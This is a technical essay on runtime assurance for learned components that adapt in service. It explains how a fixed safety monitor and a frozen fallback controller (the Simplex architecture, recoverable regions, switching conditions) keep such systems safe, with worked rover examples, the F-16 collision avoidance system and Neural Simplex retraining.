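# Runtime Assurance with a Frozen Fallback for Self-Adapting Learned Components

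## A model that adapts and a fixed one that can take over

Runtime assurance is a way of keeping a system safe when nobody can fully verify one of its parts in advance. A trusted monitor checks the system while it operates and overrides the untrusted part when needed. Engineers have worked on such designs for industrial plants since the 1990s, and fighter aircraft now use one. The same approach might also work for learned models that keep changing after deployment, often without anyone labelling the data or reviewing the changes.

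*Real-Time Fully Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Lane Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bhardwaj, Wan and colleagues, 2023) describes a lane detector for cars that adapts while in use. The network is first trained on labelled images from a driving simulator, then run on other images, including photographs of US highways. For each camera image, it outputs the lane positions and then adjusts some of its own parameters using that same image, which has no label. The adjusted network handles the next image. On a low-power Nvidia chip, the whole cycle fits into the 33.3 milliseconds between frames of a 30-frame-a-second camera, so an hour's drive would involve 108,000 updates. Its accuracy is close to that of a far slower method that needs labelled data.

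Models need to adapt because of dataset shift, in which the data a model meets in service differ from the data it learned from and its accuracy falls. On the road, weather is the obvious cause. *The Golden Subspace* (2026) tests adaptation on simulated drives in which conditions change gradually, such as from clear weather to rain. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists dense fog, brightness changes and sensor noise among the conditions that sharply degrade models which turn sensor input into a planned path. Nobody can collect and label images of a particular night's fog before the car drives into it. Retraining in the cloud needs a connection, and, as Bhardwaj and colleagues point out, the conditions may have changed again by the time the new model arrives.

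Test-time adaptation means updating a deployed model on the unlabelled inputs it receives. The *adapting component* is the model or controller whose parameters change in service. The *source model* is the model as its developers trained and evaluated it, before adaptation starts.

### Learning without labels, and how it goes wrong

Without labels there is no measured error to reduce, so adaptation has to reduce something else. The usual choice comes from Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, who minimise the entropy of the model's predictions:

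H = −Σ p(c) log p(c),

where p(c) is the probability that the model assigns to class c. Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is. The lane detector divides each of 56 rows of the image into 100 cells and picks the cell where the lane marking lies. If it spreads its probability evenly over the cells, the entropy is log 100, about 4.6. If it puts everything on one cell, the entropy is zero. Each update moves the parameters a little in the direction that lowers this number. The justification is empirical: on the corrupted images that Wang and colleagues tested, predictions with lower entropy were more often correct, and heavier corruption went with higher entropy.

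The update changes only the normalisation layers. Such a layer turns an input x into (x − μ)/σ, then multiplies the result by a scale γ and adds a shift β. The method re-estimates the mean μ and the spread σ from the new images, and it updates γ and β using the gradient of the entropy. In *Tent*, these scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the parameters. Updates continue for as long as inputs arrive.

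Entropy is only a stand-in for error, though, and the two can part company. When Wang and colleagues adapted a model of handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, its error rose from 71.3% to 79.8%. They also noted that minimising the entropy of a single prediction has a trivial solution, which is to put all the probability on whichever class already leads. Their protection against this is to optimise many predictions at once through shared parameters. (One lane image already supplies 112 or 224 predictions, depending on the number of lanes, which may be why updating after every single image is workable at all.)

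That protection can fail through *collapse*, in which the model ends up predicting one or a few classes whatever the input. Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, trace it to a bias that exists before the first update. A classifier maps images into a feature space where each class forms a cluster, with boundaries between the clusters. When the data shifts, the clusters move but the boundaries don't, so images of one class end up on the wrong side of a boundary. Entropy minimisation has no labels to identify these images as misclassified. It pushes them deeper into the wrong region and moves similar images with them, so the next update starts from a more skewed set of predictions.

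In the fog example, a classifier with 1,000 classes labelled 25.5% of images with heavy artificial fog as geysers before any adaptation, although the true share was 0.2%. After entropy minimisation, it labelled 99.3% of them as geysers. I find the medical results more worrying because the outcome depended on where the images came from.

The same procedure was also applied to a tumour detector trained at one hospital and used at two others, where about half of the samples were tumours. At the second hospital, adaptation raised the share of samples the detector classified as tumours from 37.2% to 47.6%, closer to the true share. At the third, adaptation reduced it from 15.0% to zero.

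A short calculation shows why the process ends where it does. The entropy of a prediction is never smaller than −log of its largest probability. So if every input in a batch has the same top class and the average entropy is L, that class must have an average probability of at least e<sup>−L</sup>. When L falls to 0.1, the average is at least 90%, even if no input belongs to that class. *CAMA* (2026), a paper on models that relate images to text, contains a proposition to this effect and adds that the gradient raises each input's top score the most, so the top class stays the same. *ZeroSiam* (2025) describes another shortcut, in which the network lowers the entropy by inflating its raw scores, without learning anything useful.

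These failures can happen without an alarm, because the method tracks entropy, which also falls when adaptation succeeds. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) warn in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* that such failures "often occur silently", and Nielen and colleagues make the same point about hospitals. The reported measurements of collapse come from image classification, not driving. Fang and colleagues name collapse as a risk when small errors compound over a long drive, but they tested on recorded drives, where the planner did not steer, and they reset the parameters after every scene.

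### The trouble for an assurance case

An *assurance case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a learned model, much of that evidence comes from tests of the source model. Schirmer and colleagues write the source model as p₀ and the adapted models as p₁, p₂ and so on, one for each batch of inputs. After an hour on the road, the lane detector has reached p₁₀₈₀₀₀, so the test results, even if accurate for p₀, describe a model no longer in use. The small number of changed parameters offers little reassurance, because entropy minimisation usually adjusts the scales and shifts in the normalisation layers, and changing these is enough to make the model collapse.

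The usual remedy is to retest the model after each change. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends versioning the specifications at a model's interfaces and updating them along with the model. This is sensible for a model released monthly, but it is hard to see how it could work for one that changes every 33 milliseconds.

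Switching adaptation off would make the evidence apply to the running model again, but it would leave the unadapted model's errors uncorrected. The fog classifier was already labeling a quarter of its images as geysers before adaptation.

The alternative is to let the component keep adapting and base the safety argument on other parts of the system. One of these is a *frozen fallback*, a controller, model or manoeuvre that does not change in service and can take over from the adapting component. A *safety monitor* determines which of the two has authority, and a switch makes the change. The *forward switching condition* is the test for taking authority from the adapting component, and the *reverse switching condition* is the test for giving it back. The fallback may be quite crude. For example, a *minimal-risk manoeuvre*, such as stopping the car or landing the drone, aims only to leave the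 system in an acceptably safe condition.

### Simplex

This arrangement predates test-time adaptation by a quarter of a century. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995), from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, addressed the refusal of factories to install better software. In one of its anecdotes, a research department had improved a production process and demonstrated it on a pilot plant, but the line manager refused to adopt it because the last attempt to modify the control code had brought the process down and cost thousands of dollars.

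The standard protection at the time was to run copies of the software on several computers and follow the majority output. Sha and colleagues observed that this leads to an "upgrade paradox": an upgrade installed on a minority of the computers has no effect, however good it is, but if it is installed on the majority, a bug in it takes down the system. They resolved this by no longer requiring redundant units to agree. Two controllers may give different outputs as long as both satisfy the same requirements, just as an oxygen mask can stand in for a pressurised cabin. The computers then evaluate a controller by its effect on the plant, in particular whether the plant stays within its operating limits, rather than by comparing outputs step by step.

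The result was the *Simplex architecture*. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes its usual form. An uncertified advanced controller runs the plant for performance, and a certified baseline controller can keep the plant within a safe region. A decision module, also certified, checks the plant's state and switches to the baseline controller if the plant could leave that region within the next update period. The switching rule depends on the *recoverable region*, the set of states from which the baseline controller is guaranteed to keep the plant safe.

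The 1995 design also included a procedure for replacing a unit while the plant was running. The new unit receives live inputs and computes its outputs, which the system monitors but does not use (now called *shadow mode*). Once the outputs settle, the system turns the new unit on and the old one off. In a demonstration, the team invited audience members to rewrite the software balancing an inverted pendulum and add any bugs they liked. The team reported that the changes could improve the control but could not make it worse.

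Later papers also dealt with upgrades. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) applied the design to a semiconductor manufacturing process in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi applied it to purchased components, in which the buyer cannot rule out bugs, in *Evolving dependable real-time systems*. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation from Sha's group, stated the principle more generally as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

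A self-adapting component is harder to fit into this scheme because it changes continually. In 1995, someone upgrading a system wrote a new controller, installed it, watched it for a while and could then delete the old one. Sha and colleagues expected that some runtime checks could be relaxed as the risk of a new component fell. The lane detector replaces itself 30 times a second, so good behaviour last week is evidence about last week's parameters. The monitor and the fallback therefore have to stay permanently.

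### Assurance at design time and at run time

Engineers use design-time assurance to try to establish that a component will behave before the system enters service, whereas run-time assurance is meant to keep the system safe even if the component misbehaves. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) stresses that the protective mechanism makes no use of the internal structure of the primary controller. Engineers verify the mechanism once and need not repeat the work when the primary controller changes, which makes the approach attractive for a component that never stops changing.

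In the opening example, the primary controller is a human. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. To do this, the system needed the position and motion of the aircraft, the height of the ground, and a recovery manoeuvre that would work from that state. It did not depend on anyone having verified the pilot, or on the reason he had stopped flying.

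Those needs also limit the argument. The guarantee comes from a mathematical model of how the system moves, and Hobbs and colleagues caution that it no longer holds if the real system differs significantly from the model. They also do not regard run-time assurance as a substitute for some confidence in the primary controller. Even so, the approach has lasted. Zheng and colleagues still put a Simplex design at the bottom of their scheme for systems that contain large learned models.

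### A fixed controller or the original model

The phrase "an adapting part with a frozen fallback" describes two rather different designs, and the case for one does not apply to the other.

In the *control version*, the adapting component is a controller and the fallback is a fixed controller. This is Simplex with a learned controller as the advanced controller. The monitor uses the system's physical state, such as its position and speed. Engineers can often use the laws of motion to compute the recoverable region, the set of states from which the fallback can still rescue the system, so the forward switching condition can be a test backed by a proof.

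In the *perception version*, the adapting component is a model that interprets sensor data, like the lane detector, and the fallback is the source model. The physical argument loses its basis here because Sha and colleagues assume that the state of the plant is observable, but in a car the perception model supplies much of that state. If the adapted model reports a clear lane and the source model reports an obstacle, the monitor has no label to determine which is correct. Going back to the source model replaces one reading of the image with another, from a model that the shift may already have made less accurate, and does not slow the car or move it anywhere safer.

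Real systems can mix the two. The driving models that Fang and colleagues adapt take in sensor data and output a planned path, so an update to perception also changes the plan. A car could also respond to a doubtful image with a fixed braking manoeuvre instead of the source model, if it had a reliable way to detect doubtful images.

Both versions depend on whether engineers can argue for safety without knowing how the adapting component has changed. The F-16 example suggests that they can for the control version, even when they know almost nothing about the component in charge. There is no such precedent here for the perception version, and its monitor may depend on the outputs it is supposed to check.

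## Deciding when a controller must hand over

A safety monitor has to hand over while the fallback can still keep the system safe. If it waits until the system breaks a rule, it acts too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which still obeys the rule against hitting the wall but can no longer brake in time. For a controller, engineers can often calculate how late the handover can be.

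### The recoverable region and the proof

Suppose the system moves in short steps. Let x be its state, such as position and speed, and let F(x, u) be the state that follows when a controller issues the command u. The fallback's command in state x is b(x). A set of states R is a recoverable region for this fallback if

1. R contains no unsafe state, and
2. whenever x is in R, F(x, b(x)) is in R too.

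The second condition means that the fallback, once in charge, always keeps the system inside R. R is specific to a particular fallback, so a car with better brakes has a larger R. R need not contain every state from which a rescue is possible. A smaller set that meets both conditions is just as safe, but the monitor will intervene more often than necessary.

At each step, the adapting component proposes a command u and the monitor computes the state F(x, u). If that state lies outside R, the forward switching condition is met and the fallback takes over.

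Safety follows by induction. The system starts in R. Suppose it is in R at some step. If F(x, u) is in R, the monitor lets u through and the next state is in R. Otherwise, the monitor applies b(x) instead, and the next state is in R by condition 2. The system is therefore in R at every step, and by condition 1 it never reaches an unsafe state.

This argument holds whether u came from a well-trained network, a collapsed one, or a random number generator, so the weights can change at every step without affecting the proof. The proof doesn't show that the component does anything useful, since it would also hold for a monitor that always chose the fallback.

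The argument does rest on premises about everything else:

- The plant model F predicts the next state correctly, or at least bounds it.
- The monitor knows the full state x, including every variable that affects recovery.
- The check finishes and the chosen command takes effect within the time that the proof allows.
- The switch and the fallback work as designed, and no fault in the adapting component can disable them (faults with a shared cause are a matter for the assurance argument).

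Real systems never match their models exactly, so engineers usually add a disturbance w to the model and require condition 2 to hold for every w within stated bounds. This makes the first premise easier to believe but doesn't remove it, because the proof now depends on the bounds being correct.

Condition 2 must itself be proved. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) complain in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* that many papers assume a verified fallback and a correct switching rule. Proving these is the hard part, and a region that is only assumed to be recoverable supports no guarantee.

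### A rover on a wet road

One example is a rover driving straight at an obstacle. Its state is the distance d to the obstacle and its speed v, and the fallback brakes at a constant rate a. The rover needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so R is the set of states with d ≥ v²/(2a). Condition 2 holds because d and v²/(2a) both shrink at rate v during braking, so the margin between them stays constant.

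At 10 m/s, a rover whose brakes deliver 5 m/s² stops in 100/10 = 10 m if the brakes act the instant the monitor detects the problem. In practice, sensing, computing and building up brake pressure take, say, 0.3 seconds in total. The adapting component still drives the rover during that time, and in the worst case it accelerates at 2 m/s². The rover then covers 3.09 m and reaches 10.6 m/s before it starts to slow, and braking from there takes another 10.6²/10 = 11.24 m. The monitor therefore has to hand over when the obstacle is about 3.09 + 11.24 = 14.3 m away.

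The 2 m/s² in this calculation has to be a physical limit of the motor or a limit that a fixed device enforces. It cannot come from observing how the component usually drives, because the next update may change that.

Now suppose that rain cuts the braking deceleration a to 3 m/s². The distance covered during the delay is the same, but stopping from 10.6 m/s now takes 18.7 m, for a total of about 21.8 m. A monitor that still uses the dry-road figure hands over at 14.3 m, and the rover hits the obstacle at about 6.7 m/s, or 24 km/h. The only error is the monitor's value of a. The switch works, the fallback brakes as hard as it can, and the adapting component may have been driving sensibly.

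Rain that prompts a learned component to adapt can also invalidate the switching rule, because the proof covers any change in the component but not changes in the road.

One remedy is to always assume wet brakes. The rover is then safe in both conditions, but on a dry road it hands over 7.5 m earlier than necessary. Most of the work on switching rules is about reducing this kind of excess caution while keeping the proof of safety.

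### Calculating the region in advance

The rover has two state variables and its region follows from school physics, but larger systems need a general method. The oldest one uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity V(x) that is lowest at the state to which the fallback steers the system and falls along every path the system takes under the fallback. If V starts below some level c, it stays below c. Engineers therefore pick the largest c for which the set V ≤ c contains no unsafe state, and use that set as R.

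For a linear system ẋ = Ax, where A already includes the fallback, V = xᵀPx is a Lyapunov function if P is positive definite and AᵀP + PA is negative definite. Finding such a P means solving a linear matrix inequality, which standard software does reliably. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) states that such a calculation can produce the fallback and the switching rule together when the dynamics and the limits are both linear, but that there is no comparably direct method for nonlinear systems.

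Hobbs and colleagues consider a mass on a damped spring whose position x₁ and velocity x₂ must both stay between −1 and 1. The function V = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂² decreases along every path, and the ellipse V ≤ 1 fits inside the permitted square, covering about 69% of its area. Checking a state takes only a few multiplications, but the ellipse leaves out some recoverable states. A mass at rest at x₁ = 0.95 has V = 1.08, so the monitor would hand over needlessly, since the fallback could bring the mass back from there without it leaving the square.

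Barrier certificates relax the requirement. A barrier certificate is a function h(x) that is at least zero on R and that the fallback does not allow to decrease wherever h = 0. The system has to keep h at or above zero, but it does not have to settle anywhere. The rover's d − v²/2a is an example. For systems with polynomial dynamics, sum-of-squares optimisation can find barriers automatically, though Hobbs and colleagues rate the computation it needs as moderate to high.

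A barrier also allows a gentler intervention than switching to the fallback. A safety filter changes the adapting component's command only as much as needed to satisfy the barrier condition, so the rover might brake slightly instead of fully. However, the filter must solve an optimisation problem at every step, and Mehmood and colleagues warn that the problem may have no solution at some steps.

Engineers do all of these calculations before the system runs. As the number of state variables grows, the regions they can compute tend to become much smaller than the true ones, or the computation becomes impossible. The alternative is to do part of the calculation while the system runs.

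### Checking the rescue in flight

Checking whether one state is recoverable is much easier than working out the whole region of recoverable states. The monitor can simulate the fallback from the predicted next state and confirm that the path stays safe and ends in a state already known to be safe indefinitely, such as a car at rest or an aircraft circling in clear airspace. The states that pass form a recoverable region, though the monitor never computes it in full.

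The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, in service since 2014, works this way. Its fallback is always the manoeuvre that saved the unconscious F-16 pilot in 2016, which includes a pull-up at five times the force of gravity. The system projects the manoeuvre's path over a stored terrain map and starts the manoeuvre when that path, plus a buffer, meets the ground. It keeps control until the aircraft is on a path clear of the terrain. The system does no optimisation in flight, and engineers could test the one manoeuvre thoroughly in advance.

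Much of the design effort went into avoiding unnecessary interventions. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the collision avoidance system's requirements were, in order, "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions". Preventing collisions came last because pilots could switch the system off. One pilot said that a single false fly-up, in which the aircraft pulls up with no collision coming, would probably make pilots switch it off and lose its protection. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they felt they had to. The developers used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds. If the system waits until less than that remains before its pull-up would scrape the ground, an alert pilot would already have acted, so the intervention doesn't count as a nuisance. In the 2016 dive, 1.5 seconds corresponded to at least 1,350 feet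 of altitude.

The system also has a list of situations in which it must not act, including landing, aerial refuelling, very low speed, an excessive angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air), and any failure in a subsystem it relies on. If it acted after the navigation unit had failed, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. So even the best example of a fielded fallback protects the aircraft only in the conditions its designers allowed for. Here, the premises about the state and the model become practical requirements that the terrain map be accurate enough and that separate hardware and software tests confirm the inputs are sound.

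Simulation checks a finite number of points, so a path could in principle leave the safe set between two of them. Its errors also grow with the length of the prediction. Reachability analysis deals with this by propagating a set of states large enough to cover the uncertainty in the sensors and the model, and checking that no part of the set touches anything unsafe.

Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, applied this to one-tenth-scale racing cars. Their monitor computes every position the car could reach over a short horizon under the current controller's command, and does the same for an opposing car, assuming that car keeps its speed and direction. If the car's reachable positions overlap an obstacle or the opponent's reachable positions, a safety controller takes over. The team ran the monitor with machine-learned, path-tracking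 and gap-following controllers.

This test predicts where the current command leads, while the one in the induction proof checks whether the fallback can recover. The two tests give the same result only if the horizon is long enough. With a one-second horizon, our rover moving at a steady 10 m/s would get its first warning 10 m from the obstacle. That distance is just enough on a dry road with no delay and too short in every other case. The test also depends on the assumption about the opponent, since a car that swerves can leave its predicted set.

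### A stored way out

Mehmood and colleagues go a step further and drop the requirement that anyone verify the fallback in advance. Their Black-Box Simplex architecture always keeps a safe plan in memory. Each step runs as follows:

1. The unverified primary controller proposes one command.
2. An unverified fallback controller builds a sequence of commands that starts with this one and is meant to end in safety.
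3. The decision module, which is the safety monitor in this design, simulates the sequence. It accepts it only if every state along the way is safe and would remain so if the system repeated the last command forever.
4. If the module accepts the sequence, it stores it in place of the old one and executes its first command. Otherwise it executes the next command from the sequence it already has.

The proof is again by induction. The module starts with a safe sequence and replaces it only with another safe one, so it always holds a safe sequence for the current state. This is true even if both controllers are wrong. They can also be slow, because the module continues with the stored sequence if the check does not finish in time. This relaxes the timing premise considerably but not the model premise, since Mehmood and colleagues explicitly assume an accurate model.

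For a self-adapting component, the checker, its model and its definition of a safe ending must now stay fixed, rather than the fallback controller. Mehmood and colleagues cite systems that learn in the field as a reason conventional verification no longer suffices.

The first test used simulated robots crossing a circle, with a minimum permitted separation of 1.7 units. In a run with twelve robots, the module rejected the proposed sequence ten times and used the stored one instead. All the robots still reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units. With seven robots and 28 state variables, a reachability check that allowed for sensor error took about 1.5 milliseconds on a laptop, and one that allowed for disturbances at every step took about 2 milliseconds. Both times were well within the 300-millisecond control step.

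The second test used a detailed simulation of F-16s flying towards a common centre. The fallback was a set of neural networks that approximate ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft whose original lookup table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Its designers had mainly analysed encounters between two aircraft, so using it with more was risky. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass within 175 feet of each other, and anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. With the decision module and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the aircraft stayed at least 1,602 feet apart. With fifteen aircraft and 240 state variables, the networks alone caused a collision, while adding the decision module kept the aircraft at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

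The run with four aircraft shows needless intervention. Both designs were safe, but the networks alone kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, pushing them far off their direct routes. The Black-Box version let them come within 1,600 feet of each other, because a test of the actual plan can allow more than a rule that has to cover every plan.

Computing time is tighter here than with the robots. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. If a single processor simulated fifteen aircraft in turn, the speed would drop to under four times real time, so the processor could simulate about seven seconds ahead in the two seconds between decisions. An unfinished check needlessly takes control away from the primary controller, though it is not dangerous in this architecture.

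### Regions that grow in service

If the region computed before operation is too small, the system can enlarge it while running, as in the adaptive Simplex of Maderbacher and colleagues. When the primary controller proposes a command that leads outside the known region R, the monitor expands the resulting state into a small box of nearby states and computes, step by step, where the fallback would take them. If all the paths enter R, or settle into a separate closed set that contains nothing unsafe, the monitor adds the box and its paths to R. The next time the controller proposes a command that leads there, no handover is necessary.

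Both original conditions still hold after the addition. None of the new states is unsafe, and from each of them the fallback leads either into the old region, which the system never leaves, or into the new closed set. The induction proof therefore still works after any number of extensions.

When the extension fails because the fallback would behave badly from the new state, the method can try to repair the fallback. In a toy example, a variable must stay between −3 and 8, and the known region at first runs from −1 to 2. The primary controller pushes the variable up, and a first proof extends the region to 4. From 6, the fallback would keep moving the variable up past the limit, so no proof exists. A search finds that two "down" commands in a row would bring the variable back to 4, and the method adds them to the fallback. The region now reaches 6, and a second repair extends it to 8.

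The method also handles requirements with a deadline. In one test system, a pair of water tanks, if the water level in the second tank drops below 0.12 m, it must rise to at least 0.3 m within 30 time units. In a test with a controller that never let any water in, the fallback took over at the last moment when it could still meet the deadline.

In the main test, a simulated car raced on simplified versions of the Spielberg and Silverstone circuits. Computing the initial region took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer, each extension took less than a second, and each ordinary switching test took about 10 milliseconds. If an extension takes too long for the control cycle, the fallback can drive in the meantime and the monitor can use the result later. In one experiment, the car started with no known region and drove for 15,000 control cycles, or 7.5 laps. With small boxes, the monitor made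 2,945 extensions and called the fallback 123 times. With boxes four times as wide, it made 803 extensions but called the fallback 268 times, because a large box is harder to prove safe.

Repair was far slower, taking 4 hours for ten laps at Spielberg and 18 hours at Silverstone. The team recommends doing repairs in a simulator before deployment, which also keeps the fallback frozen. If the fallback were patched while in service, an assurance case would have to include the program that writes the patches.

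The region is "adaptive" only in the sense that it expands toward the states the controller tries to reach. Every proof uses the same simple plant model, which treats the car as a point that can change its speed instantly. A more serious problem for the rover is that the procedure only adds states to R and never removes them. In rain, R needs to be smaller, and any proof the monitor collected on dry tarmac may no longer hold.

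### Regions that depend on conditions

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), by Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, comes closer to what the rover needs. It computes many regions in advance, one for each range of some condition, and lets the monitor choose among them. In its example, a robot must stay within 1 m of a path, and the condition is the path's curvature. At run time the monitor works out which ranges of curvature could apply and accepts only states that lie in the regions for all of them. Knowing more about the path ahead gives a larger region. If nothing is known, the monitor accepts only the states that are safe for every curvature.

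The same idea would give the rover a short table of distances. At 10 m/s, the rover needs 14.3 m if the brakes deliver 5 m/s², 17.1 m at 4 m/s² and 21.8 m at 3 m/s². The monitor would use the longest distance it cannot rule out.

Most of the effort goes into preparation. Verifying one configuration of the fallback took about 100 minutes, and the team tried 24 configurations before choosing two. In service the check is very fast, taking 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst over 81,749 decisions on the real robot, with a control period of 50 ms. Having two fallbacks also slightly reduced needless handovers. In simulation the robot was on average 0.44 m from the path when the monitor intervened, compared with 0.41 m and 0.39 m when each fallback was used alone.

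Jäger and colleagues first tested the switch's safety in 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the proof, with a fault that reversed the primary controller's steering. Looking one control step ahead was enough, and the robot never strayed more than 0.982 m. On the real robot, again with injected faults, one step was far too few.

| How far ahead the monitor predicts | Largest deviation on the real robot (limit 1 m) |
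|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 11.44 m |
| 5 steps (0.25 s) | 2.31 m |
| 10 steps (0.5 s) | 1.11 m |
| 15 steps (0.75 s) | 0.68 m |

The proof was the same in both tests, but its model left out the real robot's wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits. A longer prediction compensates by making the monitor hand over earlier, but the team found the right length by trial and lists certified bounds as future work. The real robot's safety therefore rests partly on the proof and partly on testing, and an assurance case would have to specify which safety claims each one supports.

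The team also used the switch to protect a neural network that had learned to drive from recordings of a human operator. With a 12-step prediction, the robot stayed within 0.42 m of the path and there was about one short intervention per run, but this result comes from only three runs on an urban track. The network had finished training before it drove, although the switch would have applied the same test to a network that kept learning.

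### What has to stay fixed

The proof still holds when R changes, provided the current state lies in the new R. Enlarging R always meets this condition because the new region contains the old one, but shrinking it may not. For example, a rover travelling at 10 m/s with 15 m of clear road is inside its region for dry road. If it then runs onto a wet patch, it needs 21.8 m to stop, and no monitor can make it stop in time, however quickly it detects the change.

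The region therefore has to allow for conditions that could arise before the rescue is over. Jäger and colleagues consider every curvature that the robot might meet during the longest possible recovery. This works for curvature because the planner has the upcoming bends in advance. The rover has no such list of wet patches. If one could come at any time, the rover would have to drive at no more than about 8.1 m/s to be safe with 15 m of clear road, even while the road is still dry.

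All of this holds only if adaptation cannot change the definition of an unsafe state, the plant model (or the set of models and error bounds from which the monitor chooses), or the rule for adding states to R. That rule has to require a proof for each state added, however many times the adapting component has visited the state without an accident.

The hardest item is the estimate of current conditions. Jäger and colleagues estimate curvature by fitting a circle to nearby points on the path, and even this simple method involves a safety trade-off. An estimate from many points is steady but can miss a sharp bend and make the region too large, while one from few points follows the bend but reacts to noise and triggers needless handovers. Estimating how slippery a road is would be harder, and designers may want to use a learned estimator that works from the road surface. If that estimator is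 the adapting component, or shares its parameters, the component's weights affect R. The proof allowed those weights to change freely only because they had no influence on R, the model or the measured state.

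## Retraining during fallback and handing control back

The safety proof still holds if the fallback takes over once and keeps control forever. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that early Simplex systems came close to this, because a controller that issued an unrecoverable command stayed disabled until someone re-enabled it by hand. But a rover that stops permanently after one mistake isn't much use, and an unchanged controller could repeat the mistake if it regained control. Phan and colleagues therefore retrain the controller while the fallback drives, and return control once a reverse switching condition holds.

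### One cycle of Neural Simplex

The adapting component here is a neural network that learns by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts the network's parameters to increase a numerical reward. A full cycle runs as follows:

1. The network proposes an unrecoverable command, one that meets the forward switching condition, and the fallback takes over.
2. While the fallback drives, the network runs in shadow mode. At each step it sees the real state of the plant and proposes a command, and a simulator computes where that command would have led one step later.
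3. An adaptation module scores the proposal. An unrecoverable command earns a large negative reward, and any other command earns a reward for performance. The module adds the result to a pool of training samples and updates the network.
4. When the reverse switching condition holds, the network takes control again with its new parameters.

Let θₜ be the network's parameters at step t. The update rule is

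- θₜ = RL(θₜ₋₁, (sₜ, aₜ, s′, r′)) if the fallback is in control at step t,
- θₜ = θₜ₋₁ otherwise,

where RL is one update by the learning algorithm, sₜ is the state, aₜ is the network's proposed command, s′ is the simulated next state and r′ is the reward.

The second line means that a Neural Simplex controller's weights never change while it is driving, so the monitor can examine a new version before that version drives. The lane detector, by contrast, changes after every frame it processes in service.

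In the team's tests, it helped to collect samples at every step, including when the network was in control, although it was still updated only during fallback. Adding random noise to the proposed commands in shadow mode also helped because it produced more varied samples, and the plant never carried out the noisy commands. Keeping the pool of samples from the original training made learning steadier and let retraining start immediately.

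### When to hand back

Phan and colleagues propose two reverse switching conditions, both stricter than simply negating the forward one. Negation would return control to the network as soon as its proposed command is recoverable. This could happen right at the edge of the region, where the next command may trigger another handover.

One test simulates the network controlling the plant for T steps from the current state. Control returns to the network only if the forward switching condition would not hold at any of those steps. The pendulum and artificial pancreas experiments use T = 10. The forecast is meaningful because the weights freeze at handback, so the simulated network is the same one that will control the plant. If the network kept learning while in control, it would differ from the simulated version by the second step.

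The other test requires the plant to be more than a distance ε from the states in which the network would trigger a handover. The printed formula takes the supremum of the distances to those states, which is the distance to the farthest one, but it should take the infimum, the distance to the nearest. Phan and colleagues repeat the error in the conference version.

For example, a network might trigger a handover whenever the rover is within 1 m of either end wall of a 10 m corridor. A rover 0.5 m from the left wall is 9.5 m from the farthest state that triggers a handover, so the printed test would hand control back for any ε below 9.5 m. The rover is already in a state that triggers a handover, so its distance to the nearest one is zero and the corrected test would not hand control back.

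The switching rule in the rover experiment uses the distance to the nearest obstacle. The rover has a top speed of 0.8 m/s and brakes at 1.6 m/s². At top speed, the fallback takes over if the next step would bring an obstacle within 0.41 m, and it gives control back only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. The extra 0.4 m is the distance the rover can cover in five control steps at top speed. This margin doesn't depend on what the network does, so it would also work for a component that kept learning while in control.

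Phan and colleagues require that the reverse switching condition never hold in a state where the forward condition holds. Their claim that the choice of reverse condition does not affect safety depends on this requirement. In their switching logic, the monitor executes the network's first command after handback without applying the forward test to it, so a faulty reverse test could let one unrecoverable command through. An assurance case would need either a proof that the two conditions never hold in the same state or a monitor that applies the forward test to that first command too.

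### Rapid switching and dwell times

If the two switching boundaries are too close together, control can switch repeatedly between the network and the fallback. The network pushes the plant to the boundary, the fallback pulls it back slightly, and the network regains control and pushes it out again. Jäger and colleagues describe the same chattering in safety filters, where it makes the control jerky and wears out the actuators.

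Switching can also destabilise a plant that either controller could stabilise alone. Suppose the state is a pair (x, y) and the target is (0, 0). Controller A moves the state to (2y, 0), and controller B moves it to (0, 2x). Either one alone reaches the target from any starting point in at most two steps. But if they alternate, starting from (1, 0) with B, the state goes to (0, 2), (4, 0), (0, 8) and (16, 0). Each controller discards one number, doubles the other and moves it to the position that the next controller doubles.

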